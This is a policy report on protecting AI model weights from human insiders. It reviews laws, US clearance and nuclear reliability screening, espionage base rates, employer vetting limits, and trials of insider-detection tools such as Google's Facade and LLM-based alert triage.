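California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The law therefore covers insiders, and some sabotage as well as theft. But it lets companies choose their controls and does not require limits on outgoing data or approval by a second person.

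Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report an engineer who sold a model to a competitor. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that critical safety incidents include any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights and any deliberate, malicious modification of them. No legislature has adopted the proposal.

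The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. The code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same purpose.

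Those employees and contractors are largely the people Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Anthropic's exclusion of these insiders does not by itself break the code, because a company can run the background checks and still consider itself poorly protected against the people who pass them. But a regulator could reasonably ask how a security goal that includes insiders fits with a standard that excludes those with the most access.

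## US security clearances and nuclear posts: what screening people achieves

The approval rules and data limits at Google and Anthropic restrict what an engineer can do alone. Screening instead tries to keep untrustworthy people out of sensitive jobs, or to move them out before they do harm. The US government screens millions of people and has published decades of data on Americans who spied. Known spies are rare, at roughly one a year for every million cleared people, but two-thirds of them already held a clearance when they began spying.

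### How a clearance works

A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information. The levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and the most sensitive intelligence requires further approval. A government agency or a contractor with classified work has to sponsor the application, and the applicant normally has to be a US citizen.

The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, debts, drug use, arrests, relatives and foreign contacts. Investigators compare the answers with police, court and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them.

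Adjudicators then weigh the file against 13 guidelines, which cover debt, alcohol and foreign influence, among other things. One problem does not automatically disqualify an applicant. For example, someone with a hospital debt may pass if they are paying it off, but hiding gambling debts may lead to refusal. Applicants who are refused can appeal.

The government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years. Continuous vetting, which uses automated checks of criminal, financial and other records, has largely replaced these reinvestigations, so the government can learn of an arrest within days. But a new friendship or a growing grievance won't appear in those records unless somebody reports it.

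Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer, worked as a contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance. At 59 he began an affair with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information. He had to disclose foreign contacts, but he reported her under a masculine version of her name (Herbig, 2017, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*). He pleaded guilty and received a prison sentence of more than seven years.

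Some agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, add a polygraph, which records breathing, pulse and sweating while the person answers questions. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of the ten would also fail about 1,600 honest employees. The council concluded that the test was too inaccurate to rely on for screening staff.

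### Nuclear posts: removal without proof of wrongdoing

People who handle nuclear weapons need more than a clearance. The military's Personnel Reliability Program also assesses whether they are fit for the work, under mandatory procedures set out in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015). A certifying official, usually the person's commander, reviews their records and health and then keeps watching them. The standards apply on and off duty (Colón-Francia and Fortner, *AF improves its personnel reliability program*, 2014). The Department of Energy runs a similar programme for its own nuclear staff, with yearly medical and psychological assessments.

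The official can remove someone over an illness, debts or conduct without showing that they broke a rule. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) lists a severe substance use disorder and the official's loss of confidence in the person among the grounds for permanent removal. In less certain cases the official can suspend the person first, for example while a doctor assesses a suspected risk of suicide. A suspension lasts up to three months, and the official can extend it to a year in total.

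Between 1975 and 1984, the Defense Department's screening programme for nuclear posts covered more than 100,000 people and removed roughly 4% to 5% of them each year, according to department figures compiled by Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford. Drug use was widespread in the military at the time, so these figures may not describe the programme today. Nearly all of those removed were presumably no threat to anyone, since the programme also exists to prevent accidents. At a similar rate, an AI company with 400 engineers who could access its weights would move about 18 of them to other work each year.

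A strict programme can also lead people to hide the problems it is meant to find. Someone who expects to lose their post after seeing a psychiatrist has a reason not to see one. The suspension rule weakens that reason because it separates a temporary loss of access from a judgement about the person.

### One known spy a year per million cleared people

Herbig studied 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015, using a Defense Department database built from public sources. Dividing the number of known spies by the number of years that all cleared people spent with a clearance gives a base rate:

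209 / (3.5 million people × 68 years) = 0.88 per million per year.

This calculation needs several corrections. Herbig's 209 include people who defected, died before trial or received immunity, if there was clear evidence against them. She also included leakers and people who broke export-control laws. Among those who began after 1989, 22% had not committed what she calls classic espionage, which means passing controlled national security information to a foreign government.

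Of the 209, 62 had no clearance when they began spying, and the status of another nine is unknown. That leaves 138 to count in a rate for cleared people. Of the 62, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access, and 16 passed only unclassified information. Twelve used secrets they remembered or had kept from earlier jobs, so they could arguably be counted too, which would raise the total to 150.

Counting 67 or 69 years instead of 68 changes the result by less than 2%. The result depends much more on the size of the cleared population, and 3.5 million is only a rough average. The government counted about 5.1 million people with clearances in 2013 and 4.2 million in 2015, but Congress did not require yearly counts until 2010.

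| Average number of cleared people | Rate if all 209 count | Rate if only the 138 with clearances count |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1.2 per million per year | 0.8 |
| 3.5 million | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4.5 million | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Excluding people without clearances lowers the rate, but undetected spies make the true rate higher by an unknown amount. Herbig has no doubt that some cases have not been uncovered or made public. Marta Velazquez, a US government lawyer, became a Cuban agent in 1983, but the public learned of her indictment only in 2013. If the authorities eventually identify one spy in ten, the true rate is six per million rather than 0.6.

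The rate also counts how many people start spying in a year, which is lower than the number active at any one time. If people spy for five years on average, a rate of 0.6 per million cleared people per year implies about three known spies active per million.

Assuming a constant 3.5 million cleared people, the rate of known espionage rose from about 0.4 per million before 1980 to 1.4 in the 1980s, then fell back to 0.4. Herbig attributes part of the rise to an influx of young military personnel, many of whom failed at spying. The cleared population was probably larger than average in the 1980s, so the real peak may have been lower, and some spies who began after 1990 may still be undiscovered.

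Even an accurate rate would not show how much screening achieves. Researchers would need to compare screened people with a similar unscreened group that had access to the same secrets, and no government has run such an experiment. The rate also describes people who betrayed a state, so it is at most a starting point for estimating the risk from engineers at an AI company.

### Most spies passed the check first

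Of the 200 people whose clearance status is known, 138 (69%) held a clearance when they began committing espionage. The share fell from 81% of those who started before 1980 to 56% of those who started after 1989, partly because prosecutors came to treat more kinds of offence as espionage.

These figures may slightly overstate how many people turned after they were cleared. Cuba recruited Kendall Myers and then told him to find a job with access to secrets. He obtained a Secret clearance at the State Department and later a Top Secret one, but he is not in Herbig's list of spies without clearances. He and his wife Gwendolyn, who never had access, spied for 30 years.

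Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he sold his first secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He was going through a divorce, owed money and drank heavily. He later paid $540,000 in cash for a house and drove a Jaguar to work. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

Robert Hanssen began spying for the Soviet Union in 1979, three years after he joined the FBI, and continued on and off until his arrest in 2001. The FBI never gave him a polygraph test. He took more than $600,000 in cash and diamonds, and investigators thought he also wanted to prove that he was cleverer than his colleagues.

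Money was a motive for 41% of the spies who began before 1980, 45% of those who began in the 1980s and 28% of those who began later. Divided loyalties came second in the latest group, at 22%, followed by grievances and the wish to please someone. Checks for unexplained wealth would miss many of the recent spies, because 68% of them received no payment. Checks for foreign recruiters would also miss many, because 60% volunteered and many of the rest were recruited by family or friends.

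Over half of the latest group were at least 40 when they started, so an employer that screens people only in their twenties would miss the years when many of these Americans turned. Debt, divorce and resentment are also common among honest people, so when an employer notices one of them, asking how the person is makes more sense than accusing them.

### Why colleagues explain the signs away

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, draws on insider cases from several fields to describe mistakes that organisations kept making. The first is to assume that serious insiders exist only in other organisations. The guide also warns against expecting background checks to solve the problem or people to read warning signs correctly.

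Bunn and Sagan point out that every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known involved an insider. In the remaining cases, someone took bulk material without anyone noticing it was gone, and Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders did that too. The pattern is less informative about AI companies, because fences and guards keep most outsiders away from nuclear material, whereas hackers can try to reach model weights remotely.

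In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen might be a spy, partly because of unexplained cash in his home. The FBI did not investigate. The supervisor would have had to take a relative's word that a fellow agent was a traitor, and he had little reason to pursue the report in an agency that prized loyalty.

In 2009, an Army psychiatrist named Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, a base in Texas. Colleagues had worried about his extremist statements, and an FBI-led task force had seen his emails to a radical cleric, but the two groups did not combine their information. His written evaluations praised him despite his colleagues' concerns, and the Army was short of psychiatrists.

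Managers and engineers at an AI company have similar incentives. A manager may not want to lose the only expert on a storage system in the middle of a training run, even if that person is behaving oddly. An engineer who reports a friend risks the friendship, and possibly a career, over a suspicion that is almost certainly wrong. Jack Teixeira's supervisors in the Air National Guard likewise left his access in place after catching him misusing it.

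Companies could borrow the nuclear programmes' suspension rule, so that a report would lead only to a few weeks of narrower access while somebody outside the team investigated. Colleagues would then have less reason to stay silent. This would work only if honest people regularly lost access for ordinary reasons and got it back. Otherwise, everyone would treat a suspension as an accusation.

### What a private employer may ask

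A private company cannot reproduce a clearance investigation. It has no access to intelligence files, and US law limits how far employers can ask many of the questions that government investigators ask. The rules vary by state; the table uses federal law and the law of California, where several leading AI companies are based.

| Check | Government screening | Private employer |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Before the decision | In California, generally after a conditional job offer |
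| Credit record | Routine | With written consent; California allows it for jobs with access to trade secrets |
| Health | Routine for nuclear posts | Not before a job offer; afterwards only within the limits of disability law |
| Polygraph | Required for some posts | Barred for nearly all private-sector hiring |
| Foreign relatives and contacts | Required | Legally risky, especially if only some nationalities have to answer |
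| Outside jobs and investments | Required | Generally allowed where they could create a conflict of interest |

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that rejects someone because of an outside firm's background report must first give them a copy and a chance to dispute it. This protects applicants from mistakes, but it also means a spy who applies learns what is in the report.

Asking about outside work may be the most useful of these checks. Linwei Ding would not have been honest on a form about his company in China, but he promoted it in public, so Google might have found it by searching company registers and conference programmes for the names of engineers with sensitive access. This search is lawful and cheap if the company applies it to everyone in the same role.

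Some companies already go beyond the ordinary hiring check. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it has strict personnel vetting and monitors for insider risk, and it has hired from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its staff, according to Constantin. OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, its head of corporate security in August 2025. Neither company has published how many applicants or employees its vetting has stopped.

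### When the applicant is someone else

A background check investigates the person named on the application, so an impostor who uses the identity of a real American with a clean record can pass.

In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that sells computer security training, hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen US identity. The company had held four video interviews and run a background check. The applicant had altered a stock photograph with AI to match his face. KnowBe4 noticed his new laptop loading malicious software and cut the laptop off within about half an hour.

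North Korean workers like him usually want wages, much of which goes to their government, but some have stolen data or extorted their employers. They need helpers in the United States to receive the company laptops and keep them online, so that the workers appear to be in the country. One helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, pleaded guilty and received an eight-and-a-half-year prison sentence in 2025. Her scheme placed workers at more than 300 US companies and brought in about $17 million.

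The best check is for someone from the company to meet the new employee in person, compare their face with an original identity document and hand over the laptop. Repeating this before granting production access would also catch someone who passed the interviews and then let another person do the job. In-person checks cost little compared with an engineer's salary, though they are harder to arrange for contractors abroad. They would not catch an applicant who gives a real name and already works for a foreign intelligence service.

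### What Washington has offered

A government could check a company's job applicants against its intelligence files, which the company cannot do itself. Companies can currently get this check through a contract for classified work, which allows some of their staff to get clearances. But model weights are not generally classified, so engineers who maintain the servers for a commercial model usually have no reason to be sponsored for a clearance.

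The US measures of 2026 do little to change this. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary process for the government to examine powerful models before release. It mentions insider risk only among the conditions for giving the government access to a model, and contains nothing about vetting company staff.

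Officials and companies agreed on the details of that process in August, but the administration did not publish them. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), models under review would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and companies would limit their own employees' access for up to 30 days. That would be a real but temporary restriction on insiders. It is unknown whether the unpublished terms also include vetting.

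On 29 September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these layers is staff vetting, although an auditor could choose to look at it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and officials announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

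Section 1513 of the defence act passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to write security standards that address insider threats, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that the standards will cover AI that the Pentagon acquires, including its weights and source code. A company that sells the Pentagon the same model it sells to the public might then have to protect both copies. Another section requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by states, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025).

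A House amendment proposed in June 2026 came closest to the subject. It would have the government advise AI contractors on vetting staff and identify which jobs and training infrastructure need more protection, but contractors would not have to follow the advice (House Rules Committee, 2026).

Military investigators say they also informally help technology companies guard against foreign spies, though some executives complain that the help is often one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*). Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Marketplace (*AI labs are becoming espionage targets*, 2026) that AI companies handle technology vital to defence without the security and oversight expected of defence contractors. Requiring clearances for every engineer with access to the weights would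 narrow that gap, but it would also exclude most non-citizens and give the government a say in whom private companies employ.

### The argument over nationality

Supporters of screening by nationality point to the pressure states can put on their own citizens. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to assist state intelligence work, and a government can threaten relatives who still live in the country. Ding is a Chinese citizen, and Alzabarah is a Saudi citizen. The clearance system is largely closed to foreigners, so supporters can reasonably ask why a company with equally valuable secrets should be more open.

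The cases also include people whom a nationality rule would have missed. Saudi officials cultivated Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, before they approached Alzabarah. Ames and Hanssen were born in the United States and spied for a country to which neither had family ties. Secrecy News reported in 2008 that 65% of the American spies in an earlier edition of Herbig's study were native born. The study covers only US citizens, so that figure cannot be used to determine how risky foreign employees are.

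The Cato Institute (2021) estimated that in an average year between 1990 and 2019, about one foreign-born person in 2.2 million committed an espionage-related crime and was caught. Companies were the victims in only 16.3% of espionage cases. The institute generally favours more immigration. The one-in-2.2-million rate also covers children, retirees and millions of others with no access to anything worth stealing, so engineers at an AI company could be far more likely to spy than the average immigrant.

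Suppose foreign-born engineers are a thousand times more likely to spy, which makes the rate one in 2,200 a year. A company that barred 160 of them from sensitive work would then avoid about one detectable spy every 14 years, minus any risk from their replacements. One theft of model weights in 14 years is serious, but preventing it would exclude about 160 honest people. The company could probably reduce the risk more by requiring everyone to get a second person's approval.

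It would also lose much of its workforce. About two in five US software developers were born abroad. According to the think tank MacroPolo, slightly more of the leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China than in the United States. Non-research engineers at AI companies may differ from both groups, but a broad ban would clearly exclude many of them.

A company that restricted jobs by nationality or citizenship would probably break the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, and immigration law protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from being rejected because of their citizenship status. Employers may restrict jobs by citizenship where a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Export rules can oblige a company to get a licence before it shows controlled technology to certain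 foreign nationals, but they do not permit a general preference for citizens. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

The Justice Department's own attempt to focus on one country, the China Initiative, went badly. The department launched it in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, but many of the cases were against academics accused of not disclosing Chinese funding. *MIT Technology Review* found in 2021 that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted, though some cases were still open. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who reviewed it for the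 department, found no evidence of racial bias in the prosecutions but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

The initiative produced some convictions for real theft, and its failures were in prosecution, which requires a much higher standard of proof than a decision about access. Its effect on trust is more relevant to companies. Colleagues who share a suspect's language or background may be the first to notice a recruiter's approach, and they are less likely to report it to an employer that treats them as suspects too.

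A company can respond to foreign pressure without treating staff differently by nationality. It can ask everyone with production access to report approaches from any government, and offer help to employees whose relatives are threatened. Someone who expects support rather than dismissal has a reason to report the pressure before giving in to it. This policy would help an American with debts as well as an engineer with parents in Shanghai.

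## Trials of monitoring: how well insiders are detected

Most known American spies already held a clearance when they began spying, so an employer also needs to monitor staff after hiring them. Monitoring software records activity on the company's systems and flags what looks suspicious. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of Google's own detector on Google staff. Analysts checking ten people a day would have found three or four of the 15 volunteers who posed as attackers. Detectors score much higher on the invented data that most researchers use, but those scores are a poor guide for an employer.

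### What the software records and how it judges

A typical monitoring program runs on each work computer and records logins, file accesses, emails, instant messages, print jobs, websites visited and programs run. At one company in a US trial, this came to about 1,000 events per person per day. Servers and cloud accounts keep separate logs of who connected, what they read and how much data left. An AI company most needs the server logs, because an engineer who copies weights between two machines in a data centre may leave little more than a login record on their laptop.

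The simplest way to analyse these records is with fixed rules, such as an alert whenever someone copies more than 500 files to a portable drive. Kantchelian and colleagues say that rules work very well against the tricks they target, but that attackers' methods and a company's systems change too fast for anyone to write rules for everything. Rules can also swamp analysts with false alarms. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested 29 simple rules in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they found 1%.

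Anomaly detection looks for behaviour that is unusual for that person or for colleagues in similar jobs, so it doesn't need a description of the crime in advance. But a new project or a move to another team also changes what people do. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (Young, Memory and colleagues, 2014) also points out that an insider who starts slowly can make the misuse look like part of a normal routine.

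Language models can process the logs as text. Some systems prompt a model to assess whether the activity looks malicious. Others train a model on logs from ordinary days and score each new day by how badly the model predicts its logs, so unusual days get high scores.

### A crime series written into real records

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a trial on real records from an unnamed company. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), Senator, Goldberg and colleagues analysed the activity of about 5,500 people, with codes in place of their names.

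Real thefts were too rare to test detectors against, so an independent red team (people who play the attacker) invented some. The team, led by CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, based its plots on documented insider cases. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* (Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team scripted the plots like episodes of a crime series. The team chose real employees whose jobs and habits suited each part and added the fictional activity to the records of those employees' ordinary work. The detectors' developers learned the plots only after submitting their results.

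The red team added 13 malicious users in September 2012, active on 98 user-days (one person's activity on one day), and six in October, active on 44 user-days. In the main scenario, three colleagues conspire over email and instant messages to steal intellectual property and start a rival company.

Most of the detectors ranked user-days from most to least suspicious. Researchers often summarise such a ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious day ranks above a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect ranking scores 1, and the best ranking of user-days scored 0.979. But analysts only have time to check the top of the list, and the AUC can be misleading about what they will find there, as the results of two detectors on the September data show.

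| Detector | AUC | Malicious days in the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General anomaly detector | 0.970 | 2 of 98 | 3 of 98 | 72 of 98 |
| Conspiracy detector | 0.806 | 9 of 98 | 43 of 98 | 48 of 98 |

The general detector learned to tell real user-days from fakes that combined measurements at random, and it treated real days that looked fake as anomalies. The conspiracy detector looked for people who handled many files and exchanged messages with others who did the same. An analyst with time to review 500 user-days would have found far more malicious days with the conspiracy detector, despite its lower AUC. That detector did well because its designers had anticipated a plot much like the red team's, but it ignored 33 of the 98 malicious days because they did not fit the expected pattern.

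Another detector scored each person's activity over a whole month and ranked all six of October's fictional thieves among the most suspicious 5% of staff. Investigators would still have about 275 people to check.

Watching for a few obvious signs would probably have worked less well. When Senator and colleagues removed the 29 measurements that varied least, the general detector's AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793. Those measurements were useful only in combination with others.

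Goldberg, Young and colleagues continued the trial over 16 months with 54 inserted cases (*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, 2017). No single detector was best every month, so they combined about 40 into one ranking. The combined ranking's monthly AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93, usually close to that of the month's best detector, which nobody could have identified in advance. In October 2012, the best detector ranked a day from one of the two conspiracies 17th and a day from the other 13th out of about 150,000, so an analyst working down the list would have reached both quickly.

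The analyst would then have had to decide whether the day was innocent and find the accomplices. This often takes information that computer logs lack, such as personnel records, project assignments and working hours. The trial did not measure how well analysts would do this, because the researchers counted a malicious day as found if it ranked high enough. They also could not measure the true rate of false alarms, because nobody knew whether any of the real employees were stealing. The researchers treated them all as honest.

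### Invented employees are too predictable

Companies rarely share records like these, so most researchers test on synthetic data that Carnegie Mellon's CERT group helped to make for the same DARPA programme. It simulates an organisation's computer logs and includes a few scripted insiders. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on it in *Chimera*, and all four scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were real.

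In *Bridging the Gap* (2013), Glasser and Lindauer warned that their synthetic data had limits. They had no comparable real records to copy, so most of their settings were "largely ad hoc", and the data was much cleaner than real logs. For example, they explained that the data can confirm that a detector finds the 0.1% of people who use portable drives most, but not whether those people are more likely to be thieves, because the programmers decided how the fictional thieves behave.

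Real employees are also much less predictable than simulated ones, so Kantchelian and colleagues expect tests on CERT data to understate false alarms. Yu and colleagues asked five security experts to rate log samples for realism. The CERT samples averaged 1.78 out of 5, while records of real people in a security competition averaged 4.25. Yu and colleagues also tested detectors trained on CERT data on records from other workplaces, and the detectors often flagged nearly every innocent record. Those workplaces were simulated too, and Yu and colleagues were promoting their own replacement for the CERT data, but their result fits Glasser and Lindauer's warning.

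Some high scores also depend on information that no employer would have. *ADSAGE* (2020) traces the highest AUC reported on the CERT data, 0.99, to a detector that used whether each employee later quit. Another detector found 86% of the threats but wrongly flagged 20% of innocent records. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) lists several gaps in the data, including missing logs from the employee sign-in service, which could help reveal a stolen account.

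### Fifteen volunteers at Google

Google has used its insider detector, Facade, since 2018. Facade represents a person by the colleagues they meet with, review code with and share a manager with, and represents a document, database table or internal website by the people who have recently used it. It turns each into a list of numbers and scores how suspicious it is for the person to open the item by the distance between the two lists. An engineer who opens plans that only a distant hardware team uses will get a high score.

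Google trains Facade on real accesses, which it assumes are mostly innocent, and on made-up pairs of people and files, so it doesn't need examples of past thefts.

In the test, 15 employees, most of them software engineers, spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. One of the four targets was AI research, including source code and model weights. The volunteers used their normal logins and took nothing out of the company. Kantchelian and colleagues then ranked the staff each day by the previous week's activity and assumed that an analyst who checked an attacker would recognise the attack.

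Ten checks a day cover less than 0.01% of a workforce of over 100,000, so finding three or four attackers is impressive, though it still means missing 11 or 12. The test favoured Facade because the volunteers were looking outside their own areas. But it was also harder than a real case, in which a thief has to get the data out and other defences might detect the attempt.

Facade cannot detect the theft of files relevant to the thief's job, and Google relies on other defences for that. This is a serious gap for an AI company, because engineers who run training clusters have legitimate reasons to use the machines that hold the weights. Facade also does not cover service accounts or AI agents. If an engineer deploys code that reads the weights through a service account, a detector like this may have nothing to compare.

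### What language models throw away

*RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several language models vote on whether a log entry is malicious, with more weight given to models that have done well on that kind of task. At Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, the system cut manual review of security logs by about 90%. This figure doesn't measure how many insiders the system caught, because software that dismissed every alert would also eliminate manual review.

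Another system, *Audit-LLM* (2024), wrongly flagged 3.7% of innocent cases on one version of the CERT data, a lower rate than any system it was compared with. If a company wrongly flagged the same share of its 5,000 staff each day, its analysts would have 185 false alarms to check.

Canale found that language models reviewing alerts in the simulated company dismissed 90% of the false alarms they saw, but also 31% to 44% of the real attacks. A safer design sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when it was very confident. Using Google's Gemini 4, this design found 61% of attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day. It found only 17% of attacks of types not used in tuning, which is probably closer to the rate a company could expect against an inventive engineer.

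Canale also tried the detectors on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include a red team's activity. The detectors found that activity only once when limited to ten false alarms a day. The data contained only one kind of log, so missing information may partly explain the failure.

### Six hundred false alarms for one insider

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness. The reason is that attacks are so rare. Suppose one of a company's 5,000 staff turns malicious each year. The company's detector always catches that person, but it also flags 1% of innocent staff each month. The number of false alarms is

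4,999 × 0.01 × 12 ≈ 600 a year.

Only one of these alarms is true, so a flagged employee is innocent about 99.8% of the time. If the false alarms are spread randomly across employees, about 570 different people are flagged at least once during the year. A detector that caught only a quarter of insiders, roughly Facade's result in the Google test, would raise 2,400 false alarms for each insider it found.

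Monitoring a smaller group helps, but only part of the benefit comes from having fewer people to watch. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 staff can access the weights, and the malicious person is equally likely to be any of the 5,000.

| What the company watches | Innocent people flagged each month | False alarms a year | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that all 5,000 staff do | 1% | 600 | 600 |
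| Everything that the 400 do | 1% | 48 | 600 |
| What the 400 do on systems that hold weights | 0.05% (assumed) | 2.4 | 30 |

Watching only the 400 staff with access to the weights cuts the analysts' work by 92%, and the company misses no weight theft if the other 4,600 have no route to the weights. But each alarm is as likely to be false as before, because the chance that this year's malicious person is among the 400 is only 8%. If people recruiting insiders targeted staff with access, so that half of all malicious staff were among the 400, the ratio of false to true alarms would improve to 96 to one.

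The larger improvement comes from a lower false positive rate. Few legitimate tasks read a complete set of weights, and a company can list most of them in advance, so a full read outside that list is a strong signal. On an ordinary laptop, almost any burst of copying could be innocent. Monitoring also has to cover code deployments and administrators' commands, or it will miss engineers who reach the weights indirectly.

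### Alarms that arrive too late

A correct alarm may come too late to prevent a theft. Young and colleagues cite a CERT finding that two-thirds of known insider cases develop in less than a month. In the DARPA trial, loading and scoring a month of records took about 19 days. A version for everyday use updated its scores weekly, but a terabyte of weights can cross a one-gigabit-per-second connection in just over two hours.

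Alarms based on volume also catch the theft of many documents only after it has happened, as Kantchelian and colleagues note. Google's search of Linwei Ding's old uploads supported a prosecution, but the files had left the company's network long before the search.

To stop a theft of weights, software has to hold the transfer until a person checks it. A company could accept this at two or three false alarms a year. At 600 a year, the software would wrongly interrupt two or three people every working day, and managers would soon demand exceptions.

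Late detection is more useful against slow sabotage. If someone corrupts a training run with a month left, an alarm after a week saves three weeks of computing. Logs also help investigators work out which checkpoint is still safe to use.

### Decoys and departing staff

Decoy files, such as the fake weights that Anthropic planned to use, largely avoid the base-rate problem because nobody needs to open them for work. A company could fill a folder with random numbers, label it as the weights of an unreleased model and set an alert on it. If curious or careless staff opened it ten times a year, investigators would have ten false alarms to check instead of 600.

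A decoy works best against someone who is exploring, such as an impostor or an outsider with a stolen password. It is much less useful against the engineer who maintains the storage system and might even have created it. Most of the evidence also comes from the easier problem of catching people who use somebody else's account. Glasser and Lindauer included decoys in the CERT data, but they based people's behaviour around them on a study of real users that addressed this easier problem. Anthropic has not published how often anyone opened one of its decoys.

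Checks on departing staff also focus on a riskier group, since some thieves copy files before they leave. When someone gives notice, the company searches their past transfers and watches their account more closely until their last day. If 15% of the 400 engineers left each year, the company would do 60 reviews a year. In the DARPA trial, the red team inserted two fictional cases of theft before a termination, and the combined ranking by Goldberg and colleagues scored AUCs of 0.85 and 1.00 on them. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the detectors ranked everyone, not only people about to leave.

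What the check finds depends heavily on how far back the company searches. A 90-day search would have covered Xuechen Li's alleged copying at xAI but missed Ding's main uploads. The company also has to know that someone is leaving, and an employee who plans to steal can keep that secret until the copying is done.

### What monitoring costs the staff

Most people flagged by a detector have done nothing wrong, and some may be flagged because of who they are. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examined language models trained on CERT data. An insider's malicious days ranked above the same person's normal days 68% of the time when the score covered the whole record, including job and personality details, and 85% of the time when it covered only what the person did. In a real company, a score that includes those details could repeatedly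 flag someone just for having an unusual role or background.

Privacy law limits monitoring more in some places than in others. US federal law generally lets employers monitor their own systems for business reasons or with consent, though New York requires written notice to new staff. European data protection law requires monitoring to have a lawful basis and be proportionate to its purpose. In Germany, an elected works council, where one exists, must also agree to the technology. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights sided with a man whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned him in advance. An AI company with offices in several countries may therefore be unable to run the same monitoring system in all of them.

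Whistleblowers can look much like thieves in the logs. An engineer who wants to report a danger may read documents outside his own job, save copies and contact a journalist or regulator. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. Other state law protects anyone who reports a suspected breach of the law. Neither helps much if the engineer stays silent because he expects security staff to notice the copying first. The company may then miss warnings about its own weaknesses, such as those OpenAI staff raised with top leaders and the board.

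Analysts who monitor staff are insiders too. They can misuse their access to other people's data, and their jobs would be useful to a spy. In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that members of an internal audit team had looked up journalists' TikTok data, including IP addresses, while trying to find out which employees were leaking to them. It dismissed four people. A company can replace names with codes, as the DARPA trial did, and require approval from outside the security team before an analyst learns who a person is. It can also log the analysts' searches and have someone else review them.

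Loss of trust is harder to measure but could weaken security directly. OpenAI's staff, rather than its software, found the recorder behind the television. Employees who feel treated as suspects may be slower to report something odd, or may stop reading colleagues' code and documents for fear of setting off an alert.

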